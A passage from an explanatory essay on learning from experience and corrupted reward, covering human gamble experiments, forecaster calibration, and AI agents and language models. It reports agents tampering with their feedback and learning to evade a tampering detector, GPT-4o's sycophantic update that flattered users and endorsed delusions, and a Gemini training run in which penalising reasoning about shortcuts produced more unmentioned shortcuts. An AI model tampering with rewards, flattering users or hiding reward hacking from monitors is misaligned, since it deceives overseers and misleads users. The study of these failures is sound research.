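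People adjust how much they sample, but hardly enough to find rare events. In one experiment in the review, multiplying the payments by ten raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33. Someone who splits 33 draws evenly between the two options still has only about a 15% chance of seeing an event that one option produces 1% of the time. Competition had a much stronger effect, and it reduced sampling. In an experiment by Phillips and others, people competing with someone else typically drew once, while people on their own typically drew 18 times. A firm that has to decide before its rivals may be in a similar position.

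### What remains when the sample is accurate

Missing data explain only part of the gap, which shrinks but doesn't disappear when people see every outcome about as often as its probability implies. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart made people draw large samples that matched the true probabilities exactly, and still found gaps of about 19 and 23 points. Wulff and colleagues reviewed attempts to reduce or remove sampling error and found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results between 3.5 and 26.1. Subtracting 14.8 from 20 doesn't give the contribution of small samples, because the studies used different problems.

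Wulff and colleagues also looked at people whose samples happened to be within a tenth of the true probability, so that a 10% event had turned up in 9% to 11% of draws. Six problems had enough such cases to analyse, and five still showed the gap.

Nobody can observe w directly, so researchers assume formulas for u and w and look for the parameters that best predict people's choices. Whether this remainder is evidence that people who learn from experience have a w that underweights rare events depends on those assumptions. For example, if someone with an accurate u prefers a sure 3 to a 10% chance of 32, their weight on the 10% chance must be below 0.094, which is underweighting. With the 1992 value function, which shrinks 32 by a larger proportion than 3, the same choice fits any weight below about 0.125, and that range includes some overweighting.

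The published results therefore conflict. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found that people underweighted rare events after sampling and 14 found that they overweighted them. Three found overweighting that was weaker than after a description, one found accurate weights, and two were inconclusive. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same set of choices. In *The reversed description-experience gap* (2016), Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues reanalysed two earlier data sets and ran three new experiments. After allowing for sampling biases, they found the usual gap reversed. In one of their experiments, the fitted functions give a 5% chance a weight of about 0.04 after a description and about 0.09 after sampling.

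Whether people appear to overweight or underweight rare events can also depend on what counts as the true probability. Wulff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jarvstad and others in which people's choices implied too little weight on rare events compared with how often they had occurred, but too much compared with the probabilities those people gave when asked. They underestimated the probability of rare events, and a distorted w partly offset that error.

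People may not be using a probability weighting function w at all. Someone who averages what each button has paid and picks the higher average never uses a probability, so a better sample would help them more than a better w. About 66% of choices fitted this rule when people had seen every possible outcome, and 89% did when they had missed one. When people chose from descriptions, 55% of choices went to the option with the higher expected value.

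The gap between choices from description and choices from experience also appears without rare events. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People gambled more for gains than for losses when they had learned the outcomes from experience, and did the opposite when the gambles were described to them. The weighting of rare events can't explain this, so some other effect of learning from experience probably contributes to the results for rare events too.

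### Feedback when people already know the odds

In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) gave people full descriptions of gambles and let them choose repeatedly. People who saw the result of each choice gave small probabilities less weight than those who did not, even though they already knew the odds and so should have had nothing to learn from the results.

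In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev (2024) describes a gamble with a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. People who read the odds avoided it at first, but within five trials of feedback most of them preferred it. The chance of seeing no loss in five trials is 77%. Erev compares the resulting attitude to a belief that "it won't happen to me".

This result suggests that experience doesn't reliably correct distorted perception. Feedback countered the overweighting of rare events that descriptions produce, but it overcorrected, so people underweighted them instead. A few trials without a loss contain almost no information about a one-in-20 loss, yet people gave those trials more weight than the probability they had been told.

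One possible reason is that people rely on their latest experience. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided when to stop sampling. If forgetting were the cause, the pattern should also have appeared when the experimenter set the number of draws, since those samples were usually longer. People may instead tend to stop sampling once a few draws have made one option look good.

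### The hot stove effect

When learners can stop sampling an option, their choices determine which of their mistakes they discover. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on any stove again, even a cold one.

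Two hypothetical learners choose between two buttons. The first pays 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The second always pays 3, and both learners know this. Both start with the first button and keep choosing it unless its average payoff so far falls below 3.

| Trial | Unlucky learner | Estimate of the gamble | Lucky learner | Estimate of the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
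| 1 | Gamble pays 0 | 0 | Gamble pays 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Takes the sure 3 | 0 | Gamble pays 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Takes the sure 3 | 0 | Gamble pays 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Takes the sure 3 | 0 | Gamble pays 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Takes the sure 3 | 0 | Gamble pays 0 | 3.2 |

Further trials brought the lucky learner's overestimate down to the true value, but the unlucky learner's underestimate will stay at 0 forever because nothing it does can change it. Another 0 on the next trial would lower the lucky learner's average to 2.67 and make it stop choosing that option too. If many learners followed this rule indefinitely, three-quarters of them would permanently abandon the better option.

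Real people are less rigid, but some come close. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated three of Barron and Erev's problems with 42 students in Kyoto, who made 400 choices per problem. In the problem with the gamble above, three students tried the better button once, one tried it twice and two never tried it. The table below shows the averages, with the gamble that has the higher expected value on the left in every row.

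| Better gamble | Alternative | Chose the better gamble, Barron and Erev | Chose the better gamble, Fujikawa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of 4 | Sure 3 | 63% | 48% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 51% | 55% |
| 10% chance of 32 | Sure 3 | 28% | 22% |

Long practice did not lead most people to maximise expected value. These figures are averages over all 400 trials, so they could mask some improvement towards the end. But in the last problem, 20 of Fujikawa's 42 students chose the better button 15 times or fewer, so they had few chances to learn what it was worth.

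The hot stove effect and the neglect of rare events both lead people to avoid an option with a rare prize, but they oppose each other when the rare outcome is bad. Fujikawa argues that this is why studies in which people see only their own payoffs show strong neglect of rare prizes but no clear neglect of rare bad outcomes. However, a bad result can make someone cautious only after it has happened, which is too late if the first one is a disaster.

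The bias appears even when learners don't give up an option completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners who sample an option less when they think it inferior. Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and poorer recall all reduce the bias, but also make learners more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

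Not every experiment finds the effect. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009) reports two experiments with gambles whose chances of paying changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, but they also tended to repeat their last choice whatever the result, which kept many of them trying the risky option after a bad result.

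People can also fall into the same trap with a whole category. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) give the example of someone who wrongly expects a lecture series to be dull. They stay away and so don't discover their mistake, as they would if they had wrongly expected it to be good and attended. If they avoid all talks by economists when only the talks on accounting are dull, they will miss many good ones. Y. Liu and colleagues (2025, *Cognitive Science*) report that people stick to such simple rules even when they have many opportunities to try the options that would prove the rules wrong, and that they often fail to notice when the rewards change.

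### Seeing what the other option would have paid

The hot stove effect depends on the learner not seeing forgone payoffs, the amounts the unchosen option would have paid. If the unlucky learner in the example saw the gamble's payoff on every trial, its estimate would recover even if it never chose the gamble again.

This information helps people less than one might expect. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) compares people facing an option that gradually improved with people facing one that gradually got worse. The figures show how often participants chose the better option in the second period of the task.

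| Feedback | Option improved | Option got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff only | 44% | 67% |
| Both payoffs | 52% | 64% |

Seeing both payoffs roughly halved the difference, from 23 points to 12. The remaining 12 points can't come from a lack of information about the other option, because participants could see its payoff on the screen. They were still slower to move to an option that had become good than to leave one that had become bad.

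Showing people what the option they didn't choose would have paid doesn't stop them from neglecting rare events either. Fujikawa notes that some of the clearest evidence of this neglect comes from experiments that show people both payoffs. This makes sense if people rely on a few recent outcomes. Suppose an uninsured person saves the premium every year but has a 1% chance each year of a disastrous loss. An insured neighbour who watches for ten years has about a 90% chance of seeing only the savings.

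### Forecasters who learn from their record

The best evidence that people can correct their judgments comes from forecasting. American weather forecasters have attached probabilities to rain since 1965. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published an analysis of four years of forecasts from Chicago, showing that the frequency of rain closely matched the stated probabilities. Forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained, whatever probability they gave, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

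Murphy and Harald Daan followed Dutch forecasters who were new to giving probabilities, and gave them feedback on their record after the first year. Their forecasts improved in the second year. Since every forecaster got the feedback, practice may explain some of the improvement.

In an experiment published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained people over 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, so people can quite quickly correct a general tendency to be overconfident. The skill carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. People had apparently learned to adjust their answers to a particular kind of question.

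Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasting training on real events in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as a leader leaving office by a certain date. Some took a course of less than an hour that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In a 2016 analysis of four years of tournaments, Welton Chang and others found that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. An earlier analysis by Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and the ability to tell events that would happen from those that would not. Working in teams also helped.

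These results are impressive for so little training, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it improves forecasts of very rare events, because the Brier score hardly penalises a forecaster for ignoring such events. A trained forecaster could assign zero probability to every event with a 1% chance throughout a tournament and still show most of the improvement in score.

The tournaments also scored the probabilities people stated, not the decisions they made. Someone can learn to state a probability of 1% accurately and still give the risk too little weight when deciding whether to insure a house. Participants who were shown the odds of a gamble made a similar mistake after a few trials in which the rare outcome did not occur.

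## Controlled experiments with artificial learners

A researcher can hide the true reward from an artificial learner, show it a false one, and measure how much true reward it earns. Laboratory gambles reveal little about whether people can correct a distorted view of reward, because participants read the true payoffs on a screen. Most experiments that hide the true reward from an artificial learner use reinforcement learning. With language models, researchers have mainly measured attitudes to risk and tested whether training or self-review improves the accuracy of the models' confidence and answers.

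### A false reward in a small grid

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilising agent, which picks at random among states with high observed rewards, on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four tiles were goals with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and each empty tile gave 0.1. The agents observed their position and the displayed reward, but not which tile was corrupt.

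The comparison was with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In a softmax version, the agent chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The table shows average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | Observed reward, four goals | True reward, four goals | True reward, two goals | True reward, one goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
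| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.594 | 0.378 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.133 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.504 | 0.049 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. It kept exploring by taking a random action 10% of the time, but every return to the tile confirmed the false reward. The quantilising agents earned far more true reward when there were several goals. Their observed rewards were almost the same as the Q-learning agent's. An agent that compared the two methods by observed reward would therefore have no reason to switch to the better one.

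The quantilising agent didn't correct anything either. With four goals and a threshold of 0.8, its true reward had a standard deviation of 0.32 between runs. That is consistent with about 85% of runs ending on a goal and 15% on the corrupt tile, where the agent stayed without discovering its mistake.

Its advantage nearly disappeared with only one goal. Choosing evenly between one goal and one corrupt tile would give an average of 0.45, but the agent with the highest threshold earned 0.049. The theorem behind the method guarantees at least 0.64 at that threshold only if at least five of the 25 tiles have a true reward of 0.8 or more, and none of the grids met that condition.

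Everitt and colleagues expect the method to work well in the boat-racing game, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent could give up that 20% and choose among many winning policies. But their general version has to estimate the value of every possible policy, which makes it impractical for most tasks.

### Scores for actions that the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave their agents outside help. The agents collected apples in a three-dimensional world, where small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The distance between two blocks encoded the score that the agents received as feedback, and they could change that feedback by pushing or carrying the blocks.

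In a method called decoupled approval, the agent learns from scores that rate how good an action is, including its later consequences. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for the score of the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose an agent can either work, which scores 1, or move the blocks, which scores 0. Moving the blocks adds 10 to the next score the agent reads, and the agent currently moves them half the time.

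| Action | Average score if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score if it asks about a separate action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Move the blocks | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate actions, moving the blocks inflates both scores by the same amount, so work still scores 1 higher. In the experiment, Uesato and colleagues combined approval with Q-learning and with policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly.

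| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
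| Q-learning from true rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental contact. The best decoupled agent matched that rate. But in the Q-learning versions, most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, and less came from asking about a separate action. Uesato and colleagues had trained the neural network that gave the approval scores with access to the true rewards, so they supplied the correct judgement, and decoupling stopped the agent from corrupting it.

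The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without setting it off.

Decoupled approval relies on any tampering adding the same amount to every score, but a distorted u changes some scores more than others. Suppose the correct scores are −10 for going without insurance and −5 for buying it, and the agent's u turns −10 into −1 but leaves −5 unchanged. Going without insurance will then look better, however the agent chooses which action to ask about.

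### An agent that doubts its own learning

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, propose an agent that relies entirely on its own data. It adjusts how fast it learns according to how stable its predictions are:

1. The agent collects new experience with its current policy.
2. For each step it calculates a prediction error, which is the reward plus the predicted value of the next state, minus the value it had predicted for the current state.
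3. It calculates the variance of these errors and compares it with a running average of earlier variances.
4. If the variance is below the running average, the agent raises its "trust", a number between 0 and 1, by a small fixed amount. Otherwise it lowers its trust by a larger amount.
5. It sets its learning rate according to its trust. While trust is below a threshold, the rate cannot exceed its normal level.
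6. It updates its policy at that rate.

The agent is meant to learn cautiously while something seems wrong and resume once its predictions settle down. A steady corruption does not trigger this caution. Suppose an agent has a 1% yearly chance of losing 1,000 and correctly predicts an average loss of 10 a year. The variance of its errors is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. For an agent that registers the loss as 100, the variance is 99, so by this measure its learning looks more reliable than the accurate agent's.

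A distortion that began halfway through training could raise the variance, because the old predictions would no longer fit, but the signal would fade as the agent learned to predict the distorted rewards. A rare event such as a flood causes the opposite problem in an agent with accurate perception. Its prediction errors jump, its trust falls, and it learns less from the flood than it should.

The rule may also reduce trust when nothing is wrong. Suppose trust rises by 0.01 when the variance is below its running average and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Trust then stays level only if the variance is below average in five updates out of six. If the variance fluctuates around a constant level, it will be below average about half the time, and trust will drift to zero whether the rewards are true or false.

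Zhang and colleagues tested recovery from temporary corruption, an easier problem than steady corruption. They took 23 saved versions of an agent and, for a limited period of learning, randomly reversed the sign of the agent's estimates of how much better an action was than expected, so that good actions sometimes became less likely. Then they stopped interfering and watched the agent recover. They report that their method reached a higher final return than the ordinary algorithm in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. A method with no real advantage would win 13 or more cases about one time in three. The method did best after moderate collapses, recovering more efficiently in six of eight cases.

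Even these results provide little evidence about the variance rule, because the paper describes a different trigger in its experiments, where the agent cuts its learning rate by 15% when its return drops sharply between updates. The experimenters also ended the interference themselves, so recovery meant resuming work with a sound signal. The paper's conclusion that the method substantially reduces failures under reward corruption goes well beyond this evidence.

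### Agents with prospect theory built in

Researchers who build agents on cumulative prospect theory usually choose the value function u and the weighting function w in advance. Brihaye and colleagues use the standard functions with the 1992 parameter values, and *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (2026) likewise assumes both functions. Such an agent can learn which action is best according to these functions, but it has no way to evaluate the functions themselves.

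An agent can learn successfully by its own distorted standard and still keep losing true reward. *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Kunisetty and Ghosh, 2026) studies players who compete for options and learn their value by trying them. The algorithm takes the probability weighting function w as an input and measures regret in distorted value. Suppose one option pays 80 with probability 0.1 and another pays 10 with probability 0.9. Their average payoffs are 8 and 9, but the 1992 version of w for gains values them at 14.9 and 7.1. A player without competitors would settle on the first option. Its distorted regret would almost stop growing, while it earned an average of 1 less per round than it would from the second option.

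Kunisetty and Ghosh also allow for corrupted rewards, as long as the total corruption is limited. Their guarantee on regret weakens at least in proportion to that total. A steady distortion of every reward adds to the total in each round, so the guarantee becomes useless against it.

In some models, one part of u does change with experience. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates games between agents that maximise expected reward and agents that follow prospect theory, as a model of AI systems competing with people. The prospect-theory agents use the usual formulas, but their reference point, the result that counts as neither a gain nor a loss, adapts to past results. An agent that has lost 10 a year for long enough will treat that loss as normal and give it a value of zero, so this adaptation isn't correction and may make an error harder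 to notice.

Other work varies agents' attitudes to risk without examining which attitude is right. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) trains policies across a range of prospect-theory settings to represent different people. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) changes the weights on good and bad outcomes during training so that a navigating agent explores more widely.

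The closest recent work to learning w is *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers another agent's distortion from its choices. The method starts with a list of candidate functions and repeatedly asks the agent to choose between two options. It selects each question by comparing two candidates, either the two most probable or two chosen at random. After each answer, it raises the probability of the candidates under which that choice was good. It finally takes the most probable function as the agent's preference.

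The method is meant to serve that preference, so it treats the distortion as something to satisfy. An agent could apply the same procedure to its own past choices to find its w, but to correct itself it would still have to compare its weights with observed frequencies.

### Whether prospect theory describes language models

Nobody sets u or w in a language model, so researchers must infer them from its choices. Two studies from August 2025, with quite different designs, reached different conclusions about whether this makes sense. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory often predicts how models respond to gains and losses. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory fits some models and not others, and that its parameters change with the wording.

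| Feature | Payne | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Stories with three options | 35 pairs of lotteries |
| Models | 5 | 7 |
| Repetitions per model | 25 for each version of a story | 256 for each pair |
| Test | Compare a gain version with a loss version | Fit formulas for u and w to the choices |
| Reasoning | Two of the models reasoned at length | No reasoning, or no expected-value calculations |
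| Smallest stated probability | 25% | 10% |

In each of Payne's stories, the three options had the same expected value. One was certain, one succeeded half the time, and one had a 25% chance of yielding four times the certain amount. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking when the story is about losses. In a sports story, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safest option 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% in the gain version. In a story about a business merger, their choices barely differed between the two versions.

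Payne also gave two of the models the same decisions in purely mathematical form, and the effect vanished. He concluded that the models pick up attitudes to risk from the language of each situation. The sports result doesn't necessarily indicate a distorted view, because a coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left gains little from a safe half point. Taking risks may be sensible if the aim is to win. Every option also had the same expected value, so no choice could worsen a model's average result.

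Wang and colleagues tested seven models with lotteries that economists had designed to measure the parameters of prospect theory in people. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, fitted the theory too poorly for their parameters to mean much. The next table shows the parameters of the other five beside the human estimates. The last column shows the result of putting each fitted parameter for w into the formula.

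| Chooser | Loss aversion | Weight on a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2.63 | 0.171 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.129 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 0.0014 |

The figure for GPT-5-Mini deserves little confidence. If it were right, the model would give a 10% chance about the same weight that an accurate agent gives a 1-in-700 chance, which would be a dangerous degree of neglect. But Wang and colleagues consider the loss aversion of 0.01 a sign of irregular choices, and the 4.00 may be a limit of the fitting procedure. Their best fits scored 0.225 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The formula also has no separate parameter for how consistently a model picks the option it values more, so the estimated curve of u may partly reflect random choices.

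The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. To find out what "unlikely" meant to a model, they offered it a choice between a known chance of a prize and an "unlikely" chance of the same prize, and looked for the known probability at which it chose each equally often. Even when the words matched the original probabilities by this measure, loss aversion and probability weighting shifted substantially in most models. Larger models were steadier, though they also varied.

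The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues used bare lotteries, which resemble the mathematical problems in which Payne's effect disappeared. Both studies found that wording changes a model's choices. They also tested models that are now old. In the work described earlier, Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models are close to risk-neutral on gambles with even odds.

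Neither study gave the models feedback, so neither tested correction. But the results suggest that correction could be difficult, because an agent can correct its w by comparing weights with frequencies only if w is stable. If a model's weight on a 10% chance depends on whether the prompt states it as a number or in words, a correction that works for one wording may fail for the other.

### Training a model to know how often it is right

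A language model can also misjudge the chance that its answer is correct, and designers have had more success correcting this error. Companies commonly train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as an answer the model knows, and the model loses nothing by being confident in a wrong answer.

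Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q as well, and added the quadratic score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If it states 70%, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, its reward is 0. With the confidence term alone, the honest answer would earn −0.21 and the deliberately wrong one 0, so the model would do best by being reliably wrong.

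The log score causes the same problem even with the term for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues therefore need a score with a limited penalty. The quadratic score limits the penalty, but it hardly penalises a model for dismissing a rare event.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some or all of the necessary paragraphs missing for two-thirds of them. It was then tested on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error was the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

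| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward seems to have made the model claim full confidence in almost every answer. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37, and on the unfamiliar questions its error would be 0.46. Both figures match the observed results.

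The new reward removed nearly all the error on familiar questions and about half of it on unfamiliar ones. Results were similar in a second experiment with mathematics problems, where the errors were 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 under the ordinary reward. The improvement transferred better than it did for the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained to judge probabilities.

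Much of the gain on familiar questions came from learning the right average confidence. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have a quadratic penalty of about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model had learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but far from reliably.

The correction came from the designers, who supplied the right answers during training. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on familiar questions and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar ones. The model trained with the new reward had errors of 0.09 on familiar questions and 0.26 on unfamiliar ones, even when they told it to skip the analysis.

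The model could have detected some of its remaining errors without being given the correct answers. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A model could detect this by sampling several answers to the same question and adding up its confidence in them, as an agent could check whether its decision weights add up to 1. The check would show that some of the confidence was misplaced, but not which answer it was misplaced in.

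### Models that review their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and others tested whether language models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. Earlier studies that reported success had often used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

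An accurate model has difficulty improving by reviewing its answers because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. At 95.5% accuracy, a review that repairs half of the wrong answers adds 2.25 percentage points, but if it also spoils more than about 2.4% of the right answers, the model ends up less accurate than before.

Training can improve a language model's ability to correct itself. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and others at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to mathematics problems. Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, also learned to recheck their steps and fix mistakes before answering.

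These models correct themselves without outside feedback when answering, but they learned to do this from rewards based on known correct answers. Such training works well where designers can check answers, as in mathematics and programming. The models' confidence doesn't necessarily become better calibrated as their accuracy improves. Damani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mei and others in which reasoning models remained overconfident and sometimes became more so as they reasoned for longer, although asking them to examine their own reasoning could help.

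None of these tests of calibration or self-review involved a rare mistake that led to a very large loss. Among the artificial learners described so far, those of Aryal and colleagues came closest to facing one, but those learners' hypotheses already included the possibility of such a loss.

Reviewing answers is a particularly awkward way for a language model to correct rare mistakes. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000, and its review catches every such answer but also spoils 1% of the sound ones. The review then spoils about ten sound answers for each dangerous one it catches, so it is worthwhile only if dangerous advice is more than about ten times as bad as a spoiled answer. To judge whether it is, the model would need an accurate utility function u, which it can't learn from a reward that treats all wrong answers alike.

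## Records of real cases

When a training signal goes wrong in a commercial product, somebody has to notice, whereas an experimenter who hides the true reward from a learner always knows how far the learner has strayed from it. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one such product failure in spring 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

### The overly agreeable GPT-4o

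OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The new signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check.

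A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a share v of the total reward, the totals are

candid: 1 − 0.5v

flattering: 0.4 + 0.5v

Training favours flattery over the candid reply once v exceeds 0.6. If v starts at 0.4 and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone raises v to only 0.55, and training still favours the candid reply. Both together raise v to 0.7, so training favours flattery.

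The learner's own results don't expose the fault. At v = 0.7 the candid reply earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so the average reward rises as the model switches from candor to flattery. It would also rise if the replies were getting better, so telling the two cases apart requires a measure that flattery does not improve.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly lacked such a measure. In one, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences and usage. These users liked the model, but their clicks were the same kind of judgement that the update had added to the training. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talk to each new model before release said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded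 well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers and the users could not both be right. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, could have settled the question because it explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted.

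OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model flattered users excessively and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The model did not correct itself, and further training on the same signals would probably have strengthened this behavior.

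This fault was also easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a shorter post about the withdrawal, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that affected one conversation in a million would reach about 500 people, and few of them would have reason to think it was more than an odd reply.

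The cause of the fault is less certain than the fault itself, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google also damaged the evidence that people would use to find the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) says the company accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

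Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

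If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown by about a quarter.

The incentive is simple to reproduce. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

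| Behaviour | Observed reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 |

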